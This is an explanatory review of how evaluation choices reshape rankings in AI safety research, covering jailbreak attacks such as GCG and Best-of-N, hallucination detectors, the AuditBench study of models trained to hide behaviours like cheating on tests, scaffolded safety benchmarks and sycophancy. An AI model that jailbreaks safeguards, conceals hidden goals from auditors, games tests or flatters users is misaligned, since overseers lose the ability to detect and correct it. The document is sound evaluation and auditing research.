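An overall order can hold while the order on individual requests changes a lot. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) ranked nine attacks under two definitions of risk, one of which accounts for a defence. It ranked them separately for each of 100 harmful behaviours and 20 sets of continuations. The rank correlation between the two definitions averaged 0.59, 0.66 and 0.79 on three models. According to the paper, an attack can keep a similar average rank while often trading places with another attack on particular behaviours.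 Someone who cares about one kind of harm, such as help with fraud, therefore can't assume that a stable overall order is also stable for that harm.

### More attempts, more successes and more mistakes

Nguyen and colleagues found a second reversal when they changed the budget. Under the model grader, rewriting had succeeded on 64% of requests to Vicuna and the fictional-scenario attack on 32%. But rewriting had run five searches of up to five rounds each, producing up to 25 replies per request, while the fictional scenario got a single reply. When Nguyen and colleagues gave the fictional scenario five replies and limited rewriting to one search of up to five rounds, the fictional scenario's success rate rose to 66% and rewriting's fell to 16%.

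Both gaps are too large to be explained by the chance selection of 50 requests, although each protocol was again run only once. The test can't isolate the effect of the number of replies, because rewriting lost four of its five starting points as well as most of its replies, and each revision in a search depends on earlier ones. A rough calculation suggests that the number of searches accounts for much of the fall. If one search has a 16% chance of success on every request, five independent searches would succeed at least once on 58% of requests, close to the 64% that rewriting originally scored.

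Methods that get the same number of replies still don't use the same amount of computation. Rewriting also calls the target model to rephrase requests and check for refusals, and the limit of five doesn't include those calls. A third protocol could reasonably limit all model calls, or computing time, and might produce yet another gap.

Repeating an unaltered request can also succeed more often than a sophisticated attack, as Chouldechova and colleagues had argued from their own experiment with such requests. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of the 50 requests to Llama 2 a hundred times, unaltered, at their software's default temperature. The success rate was zero under all three graders when they counted one reply per request. Counting all hundred raised it to 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the model grader. The best of the eight attacks, with a single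 reply per request, reached 30% on Llama 2 under the model grader.

A quick manual check put the real rate at about 42%. Nguyen and colleagues call this figure informal and subjective, but it suggests that the model sometimes complies after many refusals. The 100% rate under keyword matching includes incoherent replies that contain words from the request and no refusal phrase.

With more attempts, a grader has more chances to mistake a harmless reply for a successful attack. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, a hundred harmless replies to one request have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success, compared with 1% for a single reply. For this reason, Beyer and colleagues argue against comparing attacks that stop at the first flagged reply with attacks that submit a single polished prompt. A larger budget therefore reverses some orders through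 real successes and others through grading errors.

Best-of-N had the largest budget of any method in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, at up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it ranked first among the attacks by reported success rate but last after each rate was multiplied by the grader's precision, the share of flagged replies that people also judged harmful. In a hypothetical case, an attack with a reported rate of 60% and a precision of 20% would drop to 12%, behind an attack with a reported rate of 30% and a precision of 50%, which would drop to 15%.

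The correction is crude, though. It leaves out any harmful replies that StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled those. It also treats a request with ten flagged replies like a request with one, although the same study shows that the chance of at least one real success rises with the number of flagged replies. The study recommends collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. Its corrected figures are good evidence that Best-of-N's lead was an artefact of grading, but weaker evidence that Best-of-N is the worst of the five methods.

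### The attack's own code

Two teams using the same grader and budget can still reach different conclusions about how strong an attack is, because each has to implement it. Beyer and colleagues measured this for GCG, one of the most common baselines. They ran it on Llama-3.1-8B with 100 requests, always for 250 steps, and varied three details that papers often leave out: the chat template (the text that marks where each speaker's turn begins), the filter that removes unusable characters, and the numerical precision of the model's weights.

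Among the versions that kept the model's standard system prompt, the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. It was highest with a popular software library's default template in place of the one that Meta, the model's developer, recommends, and lowest with the weights stored at lower precision. Leaving out the system prompt cut the rate to 47%, but that is a larger change, which a careful team would be less likely to make by accident. With 100 requests, a few points of the spread could be noise.

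A single invisible character had a bigger effect. Llama 2 begins every reply with a whitespace token that its software does not add when preparing the text for an attack. A GCG implementation that did not account for this token reached a success rate of 63% after 250 steps, while one that handled it correctly reached 91%. Neither version would have produced an error message, so GCG, like Simple Grid before its rewrite, could look weak because of code that nobody had reason to suspect. A new method with a success rate of 80% would beat the first version by 17 points and lose to the second by 11.

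## Do detectors and auditing tools change places when they are tested differently?

A detector examines what a model has written, or the activity inside the model as it writes, and estimates how likely it is that something is wrong. Much of the research comparing detectors is about hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. The rankings depend on which test answers are labeled false, so relabeling the answers can change which detector ranks first.

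### From scores to a ranking

To rank detectors, researchers ask a model a set of questions and label each answer right or wrong. Each detector then scores every answer, giving a higher score to one that seems more likely to be wrong. Users must also choose a threshold above which the detector flags an answer. A lower threshold catches more wrong answers but also flags more right ones.

Most comparisons use every threshold instead of choosing one. They plot the share of wrong answers caught against the share of right answers flagged by mistake, and measure the area under the curve. This area, called AUROC, is the same measure used earlier for graders of attacks. Here it is the chance that the detector scores a random wrong answer above a random right one. Suppose two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two right ones score 0.6 and 0.1. Three of the four possible pairs are in the correct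 order, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Labelling thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so researchers often use code to compare each answer with a reference answer. One common method, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both, even if other words come in between. The usual version averages the fraction of the answer that matches and the fraction of the reference that matches, in a way that penalises extra words. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra" scores 2/7, or about 0.29. With a threshold of 0.3, the code labels this correct answer a hallucination, while the shorter answer "The capital is Canberra" scores 0.40 and passes.

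### New labels, new order

Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, tested whether such labels affect the ranking of detectors. They asked two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, roughly 11,600 questions from three datasets. They labelled the answers twice, once with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini, which judged whether each answer was correct.

The comparison covered six detectors. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to the words of its own answer. Semantic entropy samples ten answers to the same question and measures how much they differ in meaning. Length-normalised entropy uses the probabilities of the sampled answers, adjusted for length. The other three (Eigenscore, eRank and LogDet) use patterns in the model's internal activity. The table gives each detector's AUROC averaged over the three datasets, with ranks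 in brackets.

| Detector | Llama, word overlap | Llama, model grader | Mistral, word overlap | Mistral, model grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.765 (1) | 0.638 (4) | 0.765 (3) | 0.611 (4) |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 (2) | 0.686 (3) | 0.817 (1) | 0.656 (2) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 (3) | 0.760 (1) | 0.782 (2) | 0.712 (1) |
| Perplexity | 0.715 (4) | 0.725 (2) | 0.737 (4) | 0.570 (5) |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 (5) | 0.617 (5) | 0.679 (5) | 0.633 (3) |
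| LogDet | 0.545 (6) | 0.520 (6) | 0.678 (6) | 0.544 (6) |

Semantic entropy ranks first on both Mistral and Llama under the model grader. On Mistral this looks like a real reversal, because Eigenscore leads it by 0.035 under word overlap but trails it by 0.056 under the model grader. With this many questions, chance is unlikely to explain either gap, although Janiak and colleagues report a single run. On Llama, the top three methods are within 0.014 of each other under word overlap, so switching to the model grader turned a near tie into a clear order.

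LogDet is last every time, but 8 of the 30 pairs in the table swap places. That is a much smaller share than the 20 of 27 attack pairs that swapped when a model grader replaced keyword matching.

Showing the models five example answers before each question made the word-overlap and model-grader rankings more alike on Llama and less alike on Mistral. On Llama, perplexity was first and eRank last of five detectors in both rankings. On Mistral, semantic entropy was last under word overlap, 0.079 behind eRank, but first under the model grader, 0.035 ahead of eRank.

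The model grader is probably more accurate than word overlap. Three people labelled 200 of Mistral's answers, and the model grader's agreement score with them was 0.72, against 0.14 for word overlap. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the gap would be smaller on ordinary answers. Self-interest doesn't explain the result, because Janiak and colleagues had themselves introduced eRank, one of the hallucination detectors that lost most from the change.

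The paper reports that perplexity's score on one dataset dropped by 45.9%, from 0.852 to 0.584, but this headline figure divides the loss by the lower score. Measured against the original score, the drop is 31%. Neither percentage is very informative, because guessing already scores 0.5, so it is more useful to know that perplexity lost about three quarters of its margin over guessing.

### How a labelling error picks the winner

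Labelling errors can reverse the ranking of two detectors if the errors correlate with a feature that one of them uses. Suppose a model gives 50 right and 50 wrong answers, and half of each group are long. Detector A flags all the long answers and only those, so its true AUROC is 0.50. Detector B flags 70% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones, regardless of length, so its true AUROC is 0.70.

Now suppose the labelling code marks every long answer as wrong, which mislabels the 25 long answers that are right. Detector A flags 50 of the 75 answers labelled wrong and none of the 25 labelled right, so its measured AUROC rises to 0.83, while B's falls to 0.63. This puts A well ahead of B, even though A's flags carry no information about whether an answer is true.

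If the code had instead mislabelled 25 right answers at random, B would still have dropped to 0.63 on average, but A would have stayed at 0.50. Errors unrelated to the detectors' scores multiply every detector's margin over 0.5 by the same factor, here two thirds. This narrows the gaps between detectors without changing their ranking, as also happens when a grader has the same error rates on every attack method.

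Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that any such shared bias systematically distorts AUROC. They study uncertainty measures, which estimate how unsure a model is of its answer and can serve as detectors because unsure models are more often wrong. One of the simplest multiplies the probabilities the model gave to each token of the answer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.81 for two tokens but 0.35 for ten. The measure therefore treats a long answer as more uncertain even if the model was equally sure of every token. ROUGE-L tends to mark long answers wrong, so the measure gets credit for detecting errors that may not exist.

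Santilli and colleagues tested eight measures on four models and four datasets, changing only the labelling method, of which they tried seven. The ranking of the measures depended on the method used. Those that changed rank most included the multiplied probabilities, perplexity and trained probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity).

Answer length, also tested as a baseline, was competitive when the labels came from word overlap or from similarity between numerical representations of the texts, but ranked last when they came from model graders. Four people labelled each of 450 answers, and the two model-based graders agreed with them best, followed by a version of ROUGE-L that counts only how much of the reference appears in the answer. The ranking of the measures was more stable across these three labelling methods. The ROUGE-L variant doesn't penalise long answers,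 but a model could exploit it by listing several possible answers.

The threshold that turns a ROUGE score into a label is also easy to overlook. Santilli and colleagues found published evaluations that used 0.5 and others that tried values from 0.1 to 1.0. The best threshold differed between tasks, and a bad one could give almost every answer the same label.

Janiak and colleagues judged length more favourably. With the model grader's labels and five example answers, the average length of ten sampled answers ranked second among eight detectors on Mistral, with an AUROC of 0.713 against 0.732 for semantic entropy. On Llama, the best of the three length measures was the variation in length between samples, which ranked fourth with 0.751. But that measure came last on Mistral, so someone who didn't know in advance which measure to use would have done less well. The length of a single answer,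 which is closest to the baseline that Santilli and colleagues used, ranked fifth on Mistral and last on Llama, so the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

Wrong answers tended to be longer even under the model grader's labels, so length carries some real information. Length also doesn't explain every change in the ranking. On Llama, perplexity had the strongest correlation with length of the six detectors, at 0.84, yet its AUROC rose slightly when the model grader replaced word overlap. Other shared biases could be harder to spot. Santilli and colleagues suggest that a model grader and a measure based on asking a model how confident it is might both respond to the same vocabulary or writing style.

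### Did the older detectors get a fair chance?

Better labels don't correct for unequal effort in setting up detectors. A team that proposes a new detector usually also sets up the older ones it must beat, and can do so carefully or carelessly. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detectors, including its own new one, DRIFT, on six datasets. Its results show how much an apparent lead can depend on the test, and how hard it is to treat 22 methods equally.

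Whether DRIFT outscores SAPLMA, a detector from 2023, depends on the dataset. On HaluEval, a popular dataset, DRIFT scored 0.96 and SAPLMA scored 0.54, so a paper that used only this dataset could have reported a large improvement. On HaluBench, the two scored 0.915 and 0.911. On TruthfulQA, SAPLMA was ahead on 11 of the 12 models tested, by 0.037 on average, although the difference on the main model was within the margin of error.

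Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute the HaluEval result to how the dataset presents answers. The prompt contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer, so a detector can succeed by detecting differences in wording. A simple text comparison that didn't use the model's internal activity scored 0.98. When the model wrote its own answers instead, DRIFT fell from 0.96 to 0.62. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report no matching figure for SAPLMA, so this test shows that DRIFT's score was inflated, but not that the order changed. The differences between HaluEval and the other datasets don't establish this kind of reversal either, because changing the dataset changes the test itself.

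DRIFT compares a model's internal activity at several layers (successive stages of processing) and trains a classifier on the differences. Its performance seems to come mostly from choosing suitable layers, rather than from the differences between them. A simpler version, which trains the classifier directly on the activity from those layers, scored 0.95 on HaluEval. Averaged over 12 models, it beat DRIFT by 0.049 on TruthfulQA and by 0.004 on HaluBench.

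Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe the original SAPLMA as reading the last layer, but in their comparison they searched for its best layer by cross-validation, testing each choice on training data held back for the purpose. They fixed DRIFT's layers in advance. With its layer tuned this way, SAPLMA performed about as well as DRIFT, which is three years newer.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu implemented other baselines less fully. They represented HalluShift, another detector based on changes between layers, by a single number measuring the difference between two layers. Its AUROC on HaluBench was 0.31, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A score that low means that the number carries information but ranks answers in the wrong order. Reversing its sign would raise the AUROC to 0.69, just ahead of several rivals at 0.67. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report a reversed score for one of their own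 methods, which rose from 0.27 to 0.73 on TruthfulQA, but not for HalluShift. Knowing when to reverse the sign requires some labelled answers, so neither 0.69 nor 0.73 is a fair result for a detector that is supposed to work without them, but both methods should be treated the same way.

Labelled answers also explain part of the lead that DRIFT and SAPLMA hold over most other methods. Both train on 80% of each dataset and are tested on the rest, while many of the other methods use no labels. In a separate test, DRIFT scored 0.80 on HaluBench after training on other HaluBench examples, but only between 0.31 and 0.73 after training on one of the other five datasets. The trained detectors are still the better choice for someone with plenty of labelled answers similar to the ones they want to check, but the ranking is a poor guide for anyone without them.

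### Tools that work alone but don't help

The ranking of auditing tools can depend on whether they are tested by themselves or in use. *AuditBench* includes both kinds of test. In the main one, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigates a model that has a hidden behaviour. The agent can always chat with the model, and in each configuration it also gets one tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses, and a model grader checks whether any of them is right. The agent investigates each of the 56 models 16 times per tool, which makes 896 investigations per tool.

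In the standalone tests, the experimenters run a tool on a fixed set of prompts, without the agent, and collect its outputs. In one version, a language model reads all the outputs and makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. In the other, a grader that is told the behaviour decides whether each output would point an investigator towards it. The second version is easier to pass, because recognising evidence for a known behaviour is easier than working out what the behaviour is.

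Some tools produced good evidence in these tests but didn't help the agent. The benchmark paper calls this a "tool-to-agent gap" and illustrates it mostly with individual cases, so it is unclear how much the two rankings differ overall. In one case, the model's hidden behaviour was to write code that cheats on tests. A tool that lists the concepts active inside the model pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and programming.

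Tuning a tool on a standalone test does not ensure that it helps the agent, and the tool can even make the agent worse. Honesty steering alters a model's internal activity in a direction associated with honest answers. The experimenters set its strength by checking how often the steered model's outputs provided strong evidence in a standalone test, while keeping the text coherent. The agent did better on some behaviours with this tool but worse on others. Steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on these false leads.

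*AuditBench* concludes that a tool's packaging matters as much as the underlying technique. Two techniques for uncovering hidden behaviours are text completion, in which the model continues raw text instead of answering as an assistant, and user sampling, in which it writes the user's side of a conversation. The benchmark's agent succeeded about 37% of the time with chat alone, and adding plain user sampling brought only a modest gain. The agent typically used that tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary questions. The scaffolded versions of both techniques generate varied prompts and run them in batches. The agent succeeded more than half the time with either one, and they were the two best tools. As with Simple Grid, the same basic method ranked higher because of the code around it.

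Some of this gain may come from a larger token budget, since the agent's limit of 25,000 tokens doesn't include tool outputs, and one call to a scaffolded tool can return 100 responses. But quantity can't be the whole explanation. Petri, an automated auditor, gave the agent summaries of 50 long conversations selected from about 318, and overall the agent did about as well as with chat alone. The experimenters ran Petri with its default starting scenarios, most of which concern sabotage and don't match the hidden behaviours. Petri might rank higher with scenarios written for this benchmark.

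AuditBench tuned its tools on 12 of the 56 models. One of those 12 also gave the most striking success of a tool that examines a model's internals. The agent never found this model's hidden opposition to AI regulation by chatting with it, but did so in 14 of 16 investigations with an "activation oracle", a model that describes another model's internal activity in words. The overlap probably matters little for the overall ranking, because the tuning involved only a few settings and the scaffolded version of user sampling succeeded all 16 times on the same model. A stricter test would report results for the other 44 models separately.

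In a discussion of *AuditBench* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter was surprised that tools that examine internals did no better, because the hidden-behaviour models had been trained to resist questioning but not inspection. Another replied that the result counts against the current tools more than against the whole approach, since much better tools may exist. The effect of scaffolding on user sampling supports this caution about judging an approach by its current tools.

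The ranking also depends on how the audited models were trained. Some learned their behaviours from documents describing them and others from conversations demonstrating them. The experimenters then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. The scaffolded tools helped most with models trained on documents. On the hardest group, which learned from conversations and were then explicitly penalised for confessing, agents with an extra tool often did worse than the agent that could only chat.

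## Do question format and scaffolding change which model looks safest?

In *AuditBench*, the code around an auditing tool affected how well the tool worked. The code around a model can similarly affect how safe the model looks. Developers often measure safety by sending a model one question at a time, frequently in multiple-choice form, but businesses may run the model in a scaffold that splits up tasks or has the model review its own answers.

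Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran the same safety tests on six models with and without scaffolds. Gringras publicly registered the main hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. The revised version of October 2026 analyses 60,112 of the 62,808 responses. Most of the excluded responses (2,000) came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of the intended Gemini 3 Pro.

### Four tests and three scaffolds

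Three of the tests are multiple-choice, and code grades them by reading the letter the model chose. BBQ has 800 questions about social bias. In some, the passage gives the answer, and in others the right choice is that the answer can't be determined. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The sycophancy test has 500 questions, each asked after the user expresses an opinion, and the model passes if it resists the pressure to agree.

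The fourth test combines 500 requests from XSTest and OR-Bench. The model should answer the 375 that are harmless but may sound dangerous, and refuse the other 125. A language model grades the replies.

Each scaffold calls the same model several times. In ReAct, the model reasons, may use a tool and reads the result, repeating this for up to five rounds. In the critic scaffold, a second copy of the model checks the first answer for bias, sycophancy and factual errors, and the first copy may then revise it once. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into sub-questions, answers each in a separate call and combines the answers.

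Without a scaffold, 75.9% of responses were safe, compared with 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Gringras had decided in advance to treat differences within 2 percentage points as unimportant, and ReAct and the critic both fell within that margin. Map-reduce lowered the safe rate by 7.3 points, or one extra unsafe response for about every 14 questions.

Gringras tested whether this loss depended on how the data were analysed by computing a specification curve, which repeats an analysis under many combinations of defensible choices. The main curve has 18 combinations, which vary in the tests and models they include and in whether unreadable answers are counted as unsafe or ignored. Map-reduce significantly lowered safety in all 18, and in 233 of 256 in a wider exploratory set. The critic's effect was less consistent: it was slightly negative in the main analysis,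 but significantly positive in 74% of the exploratory specifications.

The small average effects of ReAct and the critic are less reassuring than they look. ReAct changed little partly because the model used a tool in only about a quarter of cases; in the rest, the scaffold stopped after one call. The critic's average combines a loss of 7.6 points on BBQ with gains of 4.1 on TruthfulQA and 2.1 on sycophancy. On BBQ questions where the passage gives the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. Only four of the eight single-test comparisons between these scaffolds and direct prompting met the 2-point standard.

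### How the answer options got lost

Map-reduce lowered scores most on TruthfulQA, by 19 points, and BBQ, by 8. It raised scores on the XSTest and OR-Bench requests, which have no answer options.

Suppose a BBQ question describes Robert and Margaret, asks which of them is forgetful, and offers the answers "Robert", "Margaret" and "Not answerable". After map-reduce splits the question, one call might receive only "Who is more likely to be forgetful?", without the option "Not answerable". The final call receives the whole question again, but also the answers to the sub-questions, which may already favour one person.

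Gringras traced 150 questions, half of them with answer options, through map-reduce. Only 8 of the 423 calls that handled sub-questions included any options. A modified scaffold then gave every call the options and an instruction to consider them. On 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA, this recovered 91% of the loss for Claude Opus 4.6, 66% for DeepSeek V3.2, 63% for Mistral Large 2 and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none for Llama 4 Maverick.

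Restoring the options also restored most of the ranking. Without a scaffold, the order on these 200 questions was Opus, GPT-5.2, Mistral, DeepSeek, Llama. Map-reduce moved Llama from last place to third and put DeepSeek last, 33 correct answers behind Mistral. With the options back, the only difference from the original order was that Llama stayed ahead of DeepSeek by 143 correct answers to 141, which is effectively a tie.

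Longer reasoning doesn't explain the loss. When Gringras asked five models to reason at length without splitting the question, their scores changed by between −0.4 and +5.5 points. On the same items, map-reduce lowered their scores by between 5.5 and 30 points.

The missing options therefore probably explain a large part of the result, but the experiment doesn't show exactly how much, because the modified scaffold also changed the instructions and Gringras tested it in a separate run on only two of the four benchmarks. A team could easily make the same omission, since the instruction for splitting up questions was general rather than written for multiple-choice tests.

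### Steady averages, changing ranks

The table gives the percentage of safe responses over all four tests, with ranks in brackets. It leaves out Gemini 3 Pro, which scored highest with every scaffold but has no valid results for sycophancy, the hardest test for the other models.

| Model | No scaffold | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 (1) | 83.2 (1) | 83.9 (1) | 69.7 (1) |
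| GPT-5.2 | 73.4 (2) | 72.6 (2) | 69.5 (4) | 66.5 (4) |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9 (3) | 70.1 (4) | 69.0 (5) | 66.8 (3) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2 (4) | 71.2 (3) | 70.8 (2=) | 55.1 (5) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0 (5) | 69.4 (5) | 70.8 (2=) | 67.9 (2) |

Opus ranks first in every column, although its lead shrinks from 12 points to 2 under map-reduce. The clearest reversal is between DeepSeek and Llama, with DeepSeek leading by 3.2 points without a scaffold and trailing by 12.8 under map-reduce. Each cell has roughly 2,500 responses, so chance is unlikely to explain either gap.

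The critic hardly changed the overall average, but it changed the ranking almost as much as map-reduce did. GPT-5.2 and Mistral each lost 3.9 points, while Llama gained 3.8. As a result, GPT-5.2 went from leading Llama by 6.4 points to trailing it by 1.3. The reversal isn't firm, because the bottom four models are within 2 points of each other with the critic, but someone choosing between GPT-5.2 and Llama would no longer see a clear difference.

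On sycophancy alone, the five models ranked in the same order without a scaffold, with ReAct and with the critic, but map-reduce changed the order. Opus fell 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%, and dropped from first place to third. GPT-5.2 went from 42.5% to 45.8% and took first place. Llama rose 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%, but stayed last. The average over the five models changed by only 0.4 points.

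The change in which model ranks first is probably real. GPT-5.2's 13.6-point lead under map-reduce is well beyond chance. Opus's original 6.5-point lead on 500 questions is closer to what chance could produce, although Opus also led with the other two scaffolds. Map-reduce mostly erased the differences among the other four models, which all scored between 29.8% and 33.4%.

Gringras looked for an explanation in the sub-questions. When they repeated the user's politics, values or opinions, the final answer was sycophantic 75% of the time, compared with 60% when they didn't. Opus's sub-questions repeated such details in half of cases and Llama's in a quarter. This fits the two models' scores moving in opposite directions, but DeepSeek's sub-questions repeated them most often, and DeepSeek lost only 4.2 points. The analysis was exploratory, and some questions may prompt both the repetition and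 the sycophancy.

Opus's first place overall also needs some caution, because Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6 and an earlier Claude model wrote the sycophancy questions. Leaving Opus out reduces map-reduce's average loss from 7.3 points to 5.6, so the finding that map-reduce lowers scores doesn't depend on Opus. But this check can't show whether the prompts and grading code developed with Opus suited Opus.

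### Multiple-choice or open-ended questions

Because answer options had been lost, Gringras tested the effect of question format directly. Five models answered 220 questions both with and without answer options. Scores were higher without the options, by 4.8 points on BBQ, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 19.6 on sycophancy.

The table shows how often each model resisted sycophancy on the 70 questions from that test, with ranks in brackets. In each format, each model answered every question once directly and once through a scaffold that included the full question in every call.

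| Model | Multiple-choice (%) | Open-ended (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 (1) | 60.0 (2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1 (2) | 75.0 (1) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1 (3) | 48.6 (4) |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1 (4) | 53.6 (3) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0 (5) | 29.3 (5) |

GPT-5.2 leads by 15 points in one format, and Opus leads by 15 in the other. One possible reason is that a multiple-choice question includes the answer the user wants to hear, while an open-ended question requires the model to write its own. Some models may be more likely than others to choose the answer the user wants when it is shown to them.

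But GPT-5.2's lead depends on the choice of questions. On the full set of 500 multiple-choice sycophancy questions, Opus leads by 49.0% to 42.5%, so a developer who used the whole test would have ranked Opus first in that format too. With only 70 questions, a 15-point gap is also not much larger than chance could produce. The experiment suggests that format can change which model comes first, but showing this convincingly would take many more questions in both formats.

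The two formats also had different graders. Code read the chosen letter in the multiple-choice version, while Gemini 3 Flash judged the open-ended replies with separate instructions for each test. The "format effect" therefore combines the effects of changing the format and changing the grader, and a grader that was too lenient towards one model's style could produce the same pattern.

Two control tests suggest that the grader wasn't lenient everywhere. Open-ended scores were 9.2 points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 1.0 point lower on factual questions about AI. But the second control had only ten questions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −16 to +15 points. A grader could also be strict about facts and lenient about sycophancy. An audit of 30 open-ended BBQ replies found no lenient verdicts, but the auditor was Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Gringras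 says a blinded human regrade would be a stronger check.

The open-ended version of BBQ barely separated the models. Every model scored at least 97.5%, and the best and worst were 2.5 points apart, or three responses out of 120. In the multiple-choice version they were 6.7 points apart, with GPT-5.2 last. An earlier account of the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, gave the average multiple-choice score as 83.0%, which was 16.2 points below the open-ended score. The revised average is 94.3%, or 4.8 points below the open-ended score, which is still 99.2%.

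That earlier account also concluded that question format explained the map-reduce result. The revised paper is right to be more cautious, because open-ended questions raised scores on BBQ and TruthfulQA, while map-reduce lowered them. Map-reduce still requires the model to choose a letter after working through sub-questions that left out the options, whereas open-ended questions don't require a letter at all.

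### What the grading code decided

An early version of the study graded the XSTest and OR-Bench replies by searching for refusal phrases, as keyword graders of attacks do. Gringras later switched to the model grader named in the preregistration and compared the two on five exploratory findings. Keyword grading would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. With keyword grading, DeepSeek appeared to become 14.2 points softer on borderline requests, but the model grader found a change of 3.6 points in the opposite direction. The rate at which intermediate calls seemed to leak information fell from 39.3% with keyword grading to 4.4% with the model grader. Only the finding that map-reduce made models refuse fewer harmless requests changed little, from 15.3 points to 13.7.

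Even the simple code that reads a model's answer letter can affect a ranking. Llama often discusses several options before giving its answer, so code that takes the first letter it finds may record an option that Llama later rejects. Taking the last letter instead raised Llama's score on one BBQ run from 76.7% to 93.0% and made little difference to the other models. In the study's 300-question BBQ comparison of six models, the lowest score was Mistral's 88.7%. The first-letter rule would therefore have put Llama last by a wide margin instead of near the middle.

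Another piece of code, which Gringras wrote for a side experiment, treated the pronoun "I" as answer option I. This error inflated the gap between two agent frameworks to 48 points, and correcting it reduced the gap to 15. The specification curve did not reveal the error, and Gringras found it only by reading the raw replies. The main study's code avoided it by accepting only letters that matched an answer option.

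### Why half a percent of the variance can matter

Gringras also divided the variance in the results by source, scoring each response 1 if safe and 0 if not. The choice of benchmark accounted for 15.1% of the variance, the model for 1.5% and the scaffold for 0.5%. Most of the rest, 77.6%, was variation between individual responses by the same model to the same test with the same scaffold.

The half a percent of variance includes the 7.3-point loss, so a small share does not mean a negligible effect. The averages for the four configurations (75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%) have a variance of about 0.0009, and individual yes-or-no responses have a variance of about 0.19, so the ratio is a little under 0.5%. A share of variance will look small whenever the outcome is yes or no and the questions differ greatly in difficulty.

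The benchmark accounts for 15.1% of the variance because some tests are harder for every model, which doesn't change the ranking. The interaction between model and benchmark, which can change it, accounts for 1.9%, more than the 1.5% from differences between models. The interaction between model and scaffold accounts for 0.5%. So which model looks safest depends heavily on the test and somewhat on the scaffold. These averages can hide large effects, such as the 47.5-point gap between DeepSeek's best and worst configurations on TruthfulQA.

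The coefficient G measures the reliability of an overall safety ranking. It estimates how much of the variance in the models' average scores reflects lasting differences between them, rather than the particular tests and scaffolds in the study. G ranges from 0, where none of the variance reflects lasting differences, to 1, where another selection of tests and scaffolds should give the same relative scores. For the five models with complete results, G was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879.

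The point estimate is low mainly because the models' strengths differ from test to test. The published estimates imply that this interaction accounts for roughly ten times as much variance as differences between models that hold across tests. Gringras projects that G would rise to 0.51 with twelve benchmarks and eight scaffolds.

The interval is too wide to show whether an overall ranking would be useless or very good. It comes from repeatedly drawing five models at random from the study's five, with repeats allowed. About a third of these draws leave out Opus, and the other four models have overall averages within 4 points of each other. Small changes to the data also move the estimate. It was 0.00 before Gringras removed the faulty records and is 0.58 without the sycophancy test.

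Rankings on a single test can be reliable even when G for the overall average is low, and the order on sycophancy was the same in three of the four configurations. Even if G were high, the scores themselves could still be unreliable. Hardy and colleagues distinguish relative reliability (whether models keep their order) from absolute reliability (whether they keep their scores). Absolute reliability can't be higher than relative reliability and is often lower. A stable order is enough for a company that only needs the safer of two models, but a regulator that requires 90% safe responses needs stable scores.

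Gringras lists further limitations. The scaffolds were plain default versions, and ReAct had only a calculator, a scratchpad and a tool for searching the prompt itself. The six models were chat models available in February 2026. The tests cover bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and excessive refusal, so they provide no direct evidence about tests for deception or knowledge of weapons.

### Rewording the grader's instructions

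Other studies have changed only the wording of a test. Several report Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that appear in the same order in two rankings minus the share that appear in the opposite order. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means half the pairs have swapped.

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote twelve versions of a grader's instructions, all with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each version to grade the same replies from six models to 400 harmful requests. The wording had a large effect on scores, with DeepSeek V3's rate of replies graded harmful ranging from 13.3% to 37.5%. One set of wordings, which called the grader a "seasoned content safety specialist" instead of, say, a "senior AI safety evaluator", was consistently stricter.

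The order of the models hardly changed. The average tau was 0.89, so, with six models, fewer than one of the fifteen pairs swapped places on average. DeepSeek was always last, and MiniMax M2 was first or tied for first in all twelve versions. The pairs that swapped were close, with a lead of under 2 points in at least one of the two orders.

Stricter instructions mostly widened the existing differences between models. They raised the harmful rate a lot for models with many borderline replies but only a little for GPT-4.1, whose rate stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%. Nearly all the sensitivity came from requests to reproduce copyrighted text, where the harmful rate changed by up to 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 points in any other category.

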